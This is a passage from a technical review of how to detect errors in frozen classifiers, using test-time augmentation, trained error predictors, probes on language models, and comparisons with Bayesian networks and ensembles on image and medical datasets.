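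A maker can keep the benefit of averaging without its risk by using the average only as a confidence score. The score should be the average probability of the class predicted from the original input. The largest average probability may belong to a different class, in which case it would measure confidence in a prediction that the device did not make.

### How well disagreement finds errors

In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) ran an early test of TTA for failure detection. They treated each classifier as a black box and made five copies of every image: mirrored, blurred, converted to gray, given higher contrast, and gamma-corrected, which changes the brightness. On STL-10, a set of object photographs in ten classes, MSP, which needs no altered copies, had a failure AUROC of 0.807. Measuring how far the output moved when the image was mirrored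 did about as well, at 0.809, and the other four alterations gave between 0.708 and 0.798.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich then trained a small network to recognize errors from the logits of the original and all five copies, which raised the AUROC to 0.846. The same network reached 0.813 with only the original logits, so most of the gain came from the copies. On an 81% accurate ImageNet classifier, the copies raised the AUROC less, from 0.866 to 0.875.

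Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, rated each method by how many independently trained networks, averaged together, would perform equally well. Most popular methods needed dozens of runs to match an ensemble of only a few networks. Test-time augmentation (TTA) was "a surprisingly strong baseline" and also improved ensembles. The researchers preferred to measure likelihood after calibration, which rewards accurate probabilities, so the result supports averaging predictions across altered copies more than counting how often those predictions disagree.

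A larger comparison draws the same line. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild alterations: a 2° rotation, slightly higher brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the vote share with the average change in confidence. For two groups of networks they also computed the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies. The failure AUROCs on ordinary images were:

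| Networks | MSP | Average confidence | Consistency score | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks, four datasets | 0.876 | not reported | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers, four datasets | 0.891 | not reported | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 frozen networks with a new last layer for CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

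The vote share does badly partly because it produces many ties, since six copies allow only seven possible values and most predictions never flip. It does not help even when the confidence is already high, as with scans A and B. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, the vote share had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, compared with 0.773 for the logit margin. That group had only about 15 errors per run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

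Kalita and Singh explain the weakness with an inequality. Take the toy classifier's logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. For a copy to flip the prediction from cat to dog, the gap of 1 has to close. The smallest change that closes it lowers cat by 0.5 and raises dog by 0.5, and its length is √(0.5² + 0.5²), about 0.71. In general, a flip requires

$$z_1 - z_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

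where Δ is the change in the logits that the alteration causes. With a margin of 4, the logits would have to move by at least 2.83.

Whether an altered copy's prediction changes depends on the margin, which the original run already provides, and on how far the alteration moves the output. Copies could add information only if wrong predictions moved further than correct ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and compared the movement within each group. It separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, so it added almost no information on ordinary images.

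This changes when the original output is misleading. On photographs with added noise, the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were badly overconfident, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Using blur as the only alteration did better, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. But on images corrupted by blur, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. When Kalita and Singh fitted a model combining confidence and consistency on clean images, it gained only 0.009 on noisy ones, so a maker would have to expect noise in advance and test for it.

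### Chest X-rays and a reversed baseline

Mahbub and colleagues report the most favorable recent result for disagreement in medical imaging. Their frozen network assigns probabilities to 14 findings on a chest X-ray, several of which can be present at once. The method runs the network on the whole image and on five enlarged crops (the four quarters and the center), then measures how far the average output on the crops is from the output on the whole image. In the test on 25,596 X-rays, an image counted as a failure if its Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities and the true labels, was in the worst quarter.

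| Score | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variance over ten altered copies | 0.584 |
| Shift under changes of brightness, contrast and noise | 0.755 |
| Shift between the whole image and five crops | 0.784 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.813 |
| Entropy of the single original output | 0.177 |

The crops beat the other alterations and came close to an ensemble that needs five trained networks. Entropy scored 0.177, far below the chance value of 0.5, so it ranked the failures almost backwards, although Mahbub and colleagues treat it as close to chance on this task. Reversing its sign gives 0.823 from a single run, better than the crops and the ensemble. They also fitted a model that combines crop disagreement with entropy and two other scores, and it reached 0.832. Removing entropy lowered its result by 0.044, while removing crop disagreement lowered it by 0.005.

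The reversal probably comes from the network's training, which used label smoothing and extra weight on rare findings. A maker with a few hundred labeled X-rays would immediately see that confidence was reversed, but a hospital without labels would not. Crop disagreement ranks predictions in the right direction without labels. On ImageNet, where confidence is not reversed, MSP had an AUROC of 0.913 to 0.923 on three networks, while crop disagreement had only 0.641 to 0.717.

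### Alterations that change the right answer

TTA assumes that the correct answer for the original is also correct for every copy. Mirroring breaks this assumption whenever the side matters. For example, if a network reports whether a collapsed lung is on the left or the right, a mirrored X-ray of a left-sided collapse shows a right-sided one. A network that reads both images correctly gives two different answers, so the monitor raises an alarm. It would raise no alarm for a network that always answers "left", because the two answers would match.

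The software can correct for this by swapping "left" and "right" in the output for the mirrored copy. Segmentation methods similarly reverse the change in their output. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes flipping the image or rotating it by multiples of 90°, running the network, and undoing the flip or rotation on the resulting outline before comparing it with the others. None of the six versions requires interpolation, and a blood vessel remains a vessel in any orientation.

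Swapping the labels does not fully solve the problem of mirroring a chest X-ray. The heart normally lies toward the left, so a mirrored chest looks like a rare anatomical condition that may not have appeared in the training data. Mahbub and colleagues left mirrored images out of training to preserve the difference between left and right, so mirrored copies would be unfamiliar inputs for their network. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) also warns against mirroring highly asymmetric regions or using mirrored copies with networks trained without flips. For two models of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, it instead added random noise to a fifth of the image points.

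Cropping can also change the correct answer. If a lung nodule lies in the upper left quarter of an X-ray, "no nodule" is correct for the other three quarters. Crop disagreement had an AUROC of 0.368 for nodules, worse than chance, compared with 0.979 for pneumonia, which tends to affect a larger area. Using 16 crops raised the nodule AUROC to 0.589. Cropping can cause the same problem on ImageNet, where "palace" and "dome" are separate classes and a close crop of a palace may show little except its dome.

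An alteration can also be unsuitable even when it doesn't change the correct answer. Tissue under a microscope has no right way up, yet flips, rotations and crops severely reduced accuracy on Medeiros's colon images. Medeiros attributes this mainly to batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales values using averages stored during training. Altered images have different averages, so the stored ones no longer fit. Disagreement between predictions then reflects the alteration more than the input. On blood-cell images, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the originals to 90.1% with changes of brightness, contrast and blur, and to 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops.

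A maker can look up which alterations the network's training included and measure its accuracy on labeled images under each one. The strength of each alteration also needs checking. Kalita and Singh's 2° rotation left the 28 × 28 retinal scans in their tests unchanged, so the rotated copy always agreed with the original prediction. On the CIFAR-10 networks, raising the strength lowered the AUROC of the consistency score from 0.903 at the mildest of five settings to 0.755 at the strongest.

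### Errors that every copy repeats

If Scan A does contain a bleed, the detector missed it all eleven times, and every disagreement score is still at its best possible value. An alteration can only expose errors that depend on the details it changes.

Kalita and Singh found many errors on retinal scans that persisted when the scans were altered. A frozen ResNet-18 with a new last layer was 62.9% accurate, yet its predictions stayed the same under 91% of the alterations. In its training set, 8% of the scans showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and 47% were normal, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The network correctly classified only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. Further training improved accuracy but did not remove the gap between stability and accuracy on the test set.

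To test whether rarity in training could cause this, they cut the bird and cat images in CIFAR-10 to 2% of their usual number and trained a new last layer. The resulting network recognized 9% of the birds and cats, while 82% of the altered copies of those images got the same prediction as the original. A bias toward common classes applies to every copy of an input, so averaging the predictions cannot remove it, and the copies will not disagree in a way that reveals it.

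A change of hospital or equipment can have a similar effect. When Mahbub and colleagues applied their X-ray network to a different dataset, VinBigData, the AUROC of crop disagreement fell to 0.614. The rank correlation between disagreement and error dropped from 0.52 to 0.03 because the network failed about equally on the whole image and on its parts.

### The cost of repeated runs

Each copy needs a full run of the network. Kalita and Singh's method takes seven runs per image, but on a laptop graphics processor it was 7.9 times slower than a single run for a VGG-16 and 15.2 times slower for a MobileNetV2, a network designed to be fast. Making the copies also takes time, which is a larger share of the total when the network is fast.

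How much of a burden the extra runs are depends on the deadline. A program that sorts CT scans for a radiologist can usually take a few extra seconds. A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so a network that takes 10 milliseconds can run at most three times in sequence, and the rest of the system needs part of that time. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but needs more memory and power. The device can also release the original prediction immediately and the uncertainty score later, but this helps only if the next component can still act on a late warning.

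Kalita and Singh's inequality can be used to skip some runs. The maker runs the copies for a set of unlabeled images in advance, records how far the logits move, and sets a margin above which a flip is very unlikely. Inputs above that margin need no copies. When the chance that an input passes this test but flips anyway was limited to 5%, the rule covered 23% of images on average. Coverage was 63.5% for transformers on STL-10 but 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Skipping runs lowers the average time per input but not the worst-case time, which a controller with a hard deadline has to plan for.

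## A second model trained to predict the first model's errors

Labeled examples can reveal an error that altered copies of an input miss because the network repeats it on every copy. The maker runs the frozen network on labeled inputs, records which answers are right and wrong, and trains a second model to predict failure. With enough labeled scans showing drusen, a second model for Kalita and Singh's retinal classifier could learn to give the answer "normal" a low score on similar scans.

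The second model can take as input the original inputs, the network's features or only the network's outputs. It outputs a confidence score, so the network's weights and predictions don't change.

### The probability of the true class

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a second model, ConfidNet, to predict the true class probability (TCP), which is the probability that the frozen network gives to the correct class. They used this instead of the obvious target, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the toy classifier gives a photograph 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, the TCP is 0.72 if the photograph shows a cat, 0.27 if a dog and 0.01 if a truck. MSP is 0.72 in all three cases.

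A true class probability (TCP) above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, because no other class can have as much probability. With *K* classes, a TCP below 1/*K* guarantees a wrong one, because some other class must have more. Between these limits, correct and wrong predictions can have overlapping TCPs. For example, if the first class is the true one, probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give a correct prediction with a TCP of 0.45. If the second class is the true one, probabilities of 0.52, 0.48 and 0 give a wrong prediction with a higher TCP of 0.48. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice.

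Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so ConfidNet has to predict the TCP. Training takes three steps:

1. The maker freezes the classifier, runs labeled images through it and computes the TCP of each.
2. ConfidNet, a stack of five fully connected layers, takes the classifier's features and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between this number and the TCP.
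3. The maker copies the feature extractor, connects the copy to ConfidNet, and trains both further at a low learning rate with dropout switched off. The original extractor still feeds the original last layer, so every prediction stays the same.

The third step increases the compute needed at inference, because each input now passes through two extractors. It can also avoid feature collapse, because the copy takes the image as input and can learn to keep details that the original discards.

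TCP has an advantage over a right/wrong label because it is graded. The label is 1 for any correct prediction, whether the classifier gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, but a TCP of 0.51 shows that the prediction was nearly an error. If the classifier makes few errors, almost all the labels are 1, which leaves the second model almost nothing to learn from.

Corbière and colleagues compared the two targets by AUPR-Error, roughly the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, averaged over thresholds that catch progressively more of the errors. On CIFAR-10, training on TCP gave 49.9% and training on the label gave 48.0%. The figures were 50.5% and 49.0% on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. The follow-up paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that making ConfidNet deeper does not improve it.

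ConfidNet improved failure AUROC over MSP on all six classifiers tested, but only by 0.002 to 0.007. On CIFAR-10, the gain was clearest at coverages between 80% and 95%, where many monitors would operate. The advantage did not carry over to a broader benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, in which plain MSP performed best overall.

### DOCTOR and the limit of what training can add

A little algebra shows where a trained predictor can and cannot help. A model trained with squared error learns the average target among inputs that it cannot tell apart. Suppose the toy classifier's probabilities are the true ones. Then 72% of such photographs show a cat and have a TCP of 0.72, 27% show a dog and have a TCP of 0.27, and 1% show a truck and have a TCP of 0.01. The average is

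$$0.72^2 + 0.27^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.59$$

This is the sum of the squared probabilities, *g*, which the software can compute from the outputs alone. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) requires no training and rejects the prediction when (1 − *g*)/*g* exceeds a threshold. This ratio is 0.69 for the photograph, and it ranks inputs in the same order as the Gini index.

ConfidNet can therefore improve on DOCTOR only where the network's probabilities are wrong. If half the photographs with these features show dogs, the average TCP is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.50. ConfidNet could learn this lower value from labeled examples, whereas DOCTOR would still compute 0.59.

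DOCTOR's failure AUROC on four image classifiers was at most 0.002 higher than MSP's. On three sets of written reviews, the gain was 0.007 to 0.023. A second version of DOCTOR first changes the input slightly in a direction computed from the network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.952, and the share of correct predictions rejected when catching 95% of the errors fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. The buyer of a sealed device cannot use this version because it requires a backward pass through the network.

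### The Dirichlet meta-model

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) uses features from up to four layers of the frozen network instead of only the last. A small trainable layer compresses the features from each, and a final trainable layer combines them into a positive number α for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The average probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means a narrower distribution.

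If the three α values for cat, dog and truck are 7.2, 2.7 and 0.1, the average probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Values of 72, 27 and 1 give the same averages, but the distribution is concentrated much more tightly around them. The sum of the α values, 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, can therefore serve as a separate score for unfamiliarity. Training rewards probability on the right class and penalizes distance from a flat distribution in which every α is 1.

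The meta-model trains on the network's own training data. Shen and colleagues add noise to validation images and stop training when the score best separates the noisy images from the clean ones. This stopping rule suits the detection of foreign inputs, where the method did very well. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the foreign images, its AUROC for detecting them was 1.000, compared with 0.864 for the entropy of the original network's output. Using only the final layer's features gave about 0.906, so most of the gain came from the earlier layers.

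The best version of the meta-model detected wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.922 on CIFAR-10 and 0.858 on CIFAR-100, against 0.921 and 0.868 for MSP. Its AUPR was better on both. But the meta-model makes its own class predictions, and Shen and colleagues graded the score on the meta-model's errors instead of the frozen network's, which makes the AUROCs hard to compare. A maker who keeps the original network as the official classifier would have to measure how well the score detects that network's errors.

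### Too few errors to learn from

A good classifier makes few errors, so its error predictor has few examples of them to learn from. A network that is 99.9% accurate on 50,000 training images makes only 50 errors on them. If it is 95% accurate on 5,000 labeled images held out of training, it makes 250 errors on those. Granese and colleagues give this shortage of errors as a reason for not training a discriminator.

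The 50 training errors also don't represent the errors the network will make in use. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies almost all of the training images correctly, including hard ones whose equivalents it will get wrong in use. The remaining errors are often on mislabeled or hopelessly ambiguous images. The correct predictions are unrepresentative too, since the TCP is close to 1 on nearly every image the network has fitted. A second model trained on these results may learn mainly to recognize labeling mistakes.

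Held-out images avoid that problem, but they do not always give a better predictor. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on the training images and then, for comparison, on a held-out tenth of the data. The AUPR-Error values were:

| Classifier | MSP | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), small network | 37.7% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
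| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.2% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.9% |

On both sets of digits, ConfidNet did worse than MSP when trained on held-out images. The digit classifier was more than 97% accurate on held-out images, so a small sample contained few errors. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 95.6% accurate on its 45,000 training images and 66.0% accurate on the 5,000 held-out images, so it made about 2,000 errors on the first set and 1,700 on the second. It was the only one of the four classifiers for which ConfidNet did better when trained on held-out images than on the training images, and it did only slightly better.

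The developer cannot test the second model on the same 250 held-out errors used to train it, because a model that memorized them would catch all 250 and might catch no new ones. The developer could train on 200 errors and test on the other 50, but the result would be imprecise. If the model caught 40 of the 50, the 95% margin of error on that 80% catch rate would be about 11 percentage points.

Because the network is frozen and the second model is small, the developer can use cross-validation instead of a single split. The developer divides the images into five parts and trains five versions of the second model, each on four parts, then tests each version on the part it did not use. Every error is then used for both training and testing, but no model is tested on its own training data. The performance estimate becomes too optimistic if the developer also uses those test results to choose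 among many designs.

A similar problem arises if the maker trains the second model on the test set that supported the product's approval. The network's measured accuracy remains valid because the network has not changed, but the maker no longer has untouched images for testing the network and the second model together.

### Predicting the size of an error

Networks that estimate a quantity have no such shortage, because every estimate is off by some amount. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, train a second model that takes the input *x* together with the frozen network's estimate *f*(*x*) and outputs a variance *g*. For each labeled example with true value *y*, the loss is

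$$\frac{(y-f(x))^2}{2g} + \frac{1}{2}\log g$$

The first term penalizes a small variance where the error is large, and the second penalizes a large variance everywhere. For a group of similar inputs, the loss is lowest when *g* equals the network's mean squared error on them. If the network misjudges four similar distances by 2, −2, 4 and −4 cm, the best variance is 10 cm², a standard deviation of about 3.2 cm.

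Bramlage and Curio's method needs no access to the network's internals, so a hospital or carmaker with labeled data could use it on a proprietary product. The second model receives the network's inputs because the noise in the data often depends on them, and the network's outputs because an unusual output can indicate that the input is unlike the data the network was trained on.

The main test used a network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph of a room. The second model had the same design and was trained on about 3,000 images, 10% of the original training data. The rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the actual error was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five retrained networks and 0.35 for BayesCap, an earlier post-hoc method that uses only the first model's outputs.

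On unfamiliar images, though, the ensemble did better. When Bramlage and Curio mirrored the test photographs, the second model's uncertainty separated them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble. The second model also underestimated the network's errors on the mirrored photographs. Adding blurred and recolored images to the 3,000 images greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar images, because it gave the second model examples of the network working under bad conditions.

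### Probes on language models

Researchers have applied the same idea to large language models using probes. A probe is a small model, often a single weighted sum, that uses a frozen language model's activations (the numbers its intermediate layers compute) to predict whether an answer is false. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne et al., 2025) uses the activations after the question and before the model writes its first word.

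They averaged the activations over the questions that the model later answered correctly and over those it got wrong. If *w* is the first average minus the second, and μ is the point halfway between them, the score of a new question with activations *h* is

$$\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The score is positive on the side of the correct answers. With 160 questions the probe was already useful, and with 2,560 it was as good as with the full 48,540. The table gives the AUROCs for four of the six models, always with a probe trained on general trivia:

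| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.579 |

The probe transferred to other factual questions, in some cases scoring higher there than on trivia, but it was close to chance on mathematics.

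Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested how much a probe adds to a model's self-assessment. They had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. They scored each solution by the probability the model assigned to "yes, correct" and, separately, with a probe on the activations behind that verdict. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the probe caught more errors than the model's probability did in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4.

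The median gain is useful but does not make the remaining answers safe. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and reviewing those flagged by the model's self-assessment catches 15% of the errors. Then 17.9% of the unreviewed answers are still wrong. A probe that catches 7.4 percentage points more of the errors lowers this to 16.3%.

A probe may also be learning which questions are hard rather than which ones this particular model gets wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict a second model's errors. These mostly did as well as probes on the second model's own activations, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions where two models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. A buyer without access to a model's internals could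 therefore get much of the benefit from a probe on an open model.

### Probes on new topics

Most tests in 2026 found that probes predict errors much less well when the topic changes. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets. Performance dropped clearly on new datasets and more on new types of question, and the drop was generally larger for more complex probes. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a consistent gap in performance between familiar and new domains across five models. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither of two kinds of probe transferred reliably between three question-answering datasets. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, the AUROC fell in all six transfers to another dataset, although the models' numerical precision and answer length changed at the same time.

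How well a probe transfers depends on how similar the topics are. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), probes were nearly perfect within a domain and scored 0.80 to 0.96 when transferred between finance and medicine, but only 0.52 to 0.74 when transferred to or from transport. A probe in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) transferred between school mathematics and olympiad problems with little loss. Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common outcome. On new datasets, probes on a Llama model kept 81% of that margin, while those on a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than always guessing the more common outcome.

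Training examples written to be false are a poor substitute for the model's own mistakes. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe direction separated prepared pairs of true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.943, but scored 0.477, no better than chance, on text the model generated itself.

### Failures that nobody has recorded

The main objection to these methods is that they learn from past failures and can miss new ones. Suppose most of a bleed detector's 250 recorded errors involve small bleeds near the base of the skull. The hospital then buys a scanner whose images contain streaks that the detector mistakes for blood. None of the recorded errors involves streaks, so the second model has not learned to associate them with errors and may give the false "bleed" result a high confidence score.

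One reply is that different errors share signs that a second model can learn, such as a small gap between the top two class scores. The transfer between finance and medicine supports this, but the failures on transport and mathematics show its limits.

Developers can also create failures in advance, as Bramlage and Curio did with blurred and recolored images. This helps with disturbances the developers anticipate, but someone who has never seen streaks might not include them.

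The second model is also easy to refit because the frozen network stays unchanged, but refitting may require many new labels. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labeled answers were enough for a useful probe, but the language models in such studies are often wrong, so a few hundred answers contain many errors. A medical network with 95% accuracy makes about 13 errors in 256 scans, and collecting 100 errors would take about 2,000 labeled scans from the new scanner. The hospital relies on the old error predictor while it collects them. Gulati and Wunder add that the score needs validating again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs.

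A distance score can catch some of the errors the second model misses, because it needs no examples of failure. The monitor would raise an alarm if the second model predicts an error or if the features lie far from those the second model was trained on. This would catch the streaked scans if the streaks alter the features, but it would also raise false alarms on unusual scans that the detector reads correctly.

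Before deployment, a developer can estimate how much worse the second model will do at a new site by training it on data from all but one hospital or scanner and testing it on the one left out. If it no longer beats maximum softmax probability (MSP) there, MSP is the safer score. The second model could still do worse than this test suggests at a site more unusual than any in the collection.

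## Failure detection compared with retrained Bayesian models and ensembles

An error predictor flags a network's likely mistakes without changing the network. Developers who can retrain can instead build a model that estimates its own uncertainty, usually with variational Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles. The extra computation is worthwhile only if these methods leave fewer wrong predictions undetected than a frozen network with a good uncertainty score does.

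### What the retrained models do

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The variational version gives every weight a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of values to train. Each training step draws a random set of weights from the Gaussians, computes the loss and adjusts the means and standard deviations. A penalty keeps the Gaussians close to a prior, because training would otherwise tend to shrink the standard deviations toward zero. To classify an image, the software runs the network with many randomly drawn sets of weights and averages the probabilities. Last-layer Laplace also produces a Gaussian over weights, but it centers the Gaussian on the trained values, whereas variational training can change all of them.

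Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and averages perhaps 50 runs. *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), lists Monte Carlo dropout among the post-hoc methods, which is accurate if the original training included dropout. A network trained without dropout hasn't learned to work with units missing, so it would normally need retraining.

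A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on inputs like the training data and disagree elsewhere. An ensemble of ten needs ten training runs and ten times the computation for each prediction. In an ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, training took about 3 hours for a single model and 25 hours for an ensemble of ten. A hospital can run an ensemble beside a frozen device and use it only as a monitor, as Fang and colleagues did with their five networks. The benchmarks below instead evaluate the ensemble on its own averaged predictions.

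### Each model makes its own errors

Suppose a frozen detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and its monitor catches 70 of the errors by sending 200 scans to a radiologist. An ensemble is wrong on 80 of the same scans, and its monitor catches 50 errors, also by sending 200 scans. The ensemble's monitor catches a smaller share of the errors (63% against 70%), but 30 errors get through in both cases. The 20 errors the ensemble avoided may have been easy to catch, because averaging mostly changes borderline predictions, which tend to have low confidence.

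Researchers disagree about which metric to use when the models being compared differ in accuracy. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, use failure AUROC. They avoid risk-coverage curves because an ensemble could have a better curve just by being more accurate, even if it ranked its errors no better than a single network. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) because a method that prevents errors should get credit for it. Failure AUROC suits choosing a score for a frozen network, while AURC suits deciding whether to retrain.

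A little algebra separates the two effects. If a model has accuracy *a* and a perfect score, all its errors are at the bottom of the ranking. Selective risk is then zero until coverage *c* reaches *a*, and (*c* − *a*)/*c* after that. On a large test set, the lowest possible AURC is therefore

$$\int_a^1 \frac{c-a}{c}\,dc = 1-a+a\ln a$$

Accuracy alone fixes this floor. Anything above it comes from imperfect ranking.

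Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet, the error predictor by Corbière and colleagues, on CIFAR-100 with a VGG-13 network. The results show why the distinction matters. AURC values in this table and the rest of the section are multiplied by 1,000, and the last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Training | Score | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | Floor | Above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
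| With dropout | MSP | 73.3% | 0.873 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| With dropout | ConfidNet | 73.3% | 0.889 | 72.7 | 39.3 | 33.4 |
| Without dropout | MSP | 75.1% | 0.874 | 70.2 | 34.0 | 36.2 |
| With dropout | MSP after dropout averaging | 75.5% | 0.875 | 67.0 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

ConfidNet has the best failure AUROC but only the third-best AURC. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that dropout averaging is superior, which is right for someone still deciding how to build a model. Dropout averaging has the better AURC because it makes fewer errors, since ConfidNet is slightly closer to the lowest AURC possible at its accuracy. For the owner of a finished network with 73.3% accuracy, ConfidNet improves AURC from 77.4 to 72.7 without changing any predictions, whereas dropout averaging would change some.

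### Familiar images

FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, covers six image datasets, which are iWildCam (wildlife photographs from camera traps), CAMELYON17 (tissue slides, some with tumors), BREEDS (animals and objects), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and a set of house numbers. It compares twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Most results are averages over five training runs. The test sets include images like those seen in training, corrupted images, new sub-types of the known classes, images from new sites, and objects of unknown classes. The benchmark includes Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image but no deep ensembles.

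With convolutional networks, dropout averaging had a lower AURC than MSP on familiar images from all six datasets. On iWildCam it lowered AURC from 62.3 to 52.6. It also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4%, which reduces the lowest possible AURC from 30.9 to 27.7, so about a third of the gain came from fewer errors and the rest from better ranking. The gain was smallest on house numbers (from 4.85 to 4.75) and proportionally largest on the tissue slides (from 10.1 to 6.9).

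With the vision transformer, dropout averaging helped slightly on five datasets but did much worse on iWildCam, where AURC rose from 86.1 to 113 and accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The two iWildCam results came from separately trained transformers with different learning rates, so dropout may not be the only cause. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained transformer with plain MSP had an AURC of 14.2, compared with 70.2 for the convolutional network, mostly because its accuracy was 91.6% instead of 75.1%. A maker who can retrain will often gain more from a more accurate network than from a better measure of uncertainty.

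ConfidNet's results varied more than those of dropout averaging. On the tissue slides it cut AURC from 10.1 to 5.0, which also beat dropout averaging, even though the network's accuracy stayed at 94.0%. On iWildCam its AURC was 143, compared with 69.0 for MSP on a network with the same 76% accuracy. Anyone adding a trained error predictor to a frozen network therefore has to compare it with MSP on labeled images from the intended use. The other retrained methods were just as uneven, and Jaeger and colleagues found none that beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures.

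### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in abdominal CT scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and diabetic eye disease. They compared nine scores, including MSP, last-layer Laplace, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of three networks. Earlier studies had often compared Monte Carlo dropout with an MSP baseline from a network trained without dropout, which mixes the effect of the training with that of the score. To avoid this, Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their networks with dropout and switched it on at prediction time only for the Monte Carlo score.

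No score beat MSP consistently across the datasets. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out the three methods that were too expensive to train again, and got the same result. The ensembles were more accurate than single networks, but they didn't consistently rank their errors better:

| Dataset | Single network | Last-layer Laplace | Ensemble of three |
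|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | 90.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Colon tissue | 83.8% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| Kidney cells | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.2% |

These figures are accuracies. On kidney cells, the ensemble would make about 318 errors per 1,000 images instead of 337. Laplace made no real difference to accuracy.

A retrained model can also be worse than the network it replaces. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which replaces the softmax with distances to class centers, reached only 56.1% accuracy on the breast scans, and Bernhardt and colleagues could not find settings that made it competitive there. The 18-point drop is meaningful even on a dataset of only 780 images.

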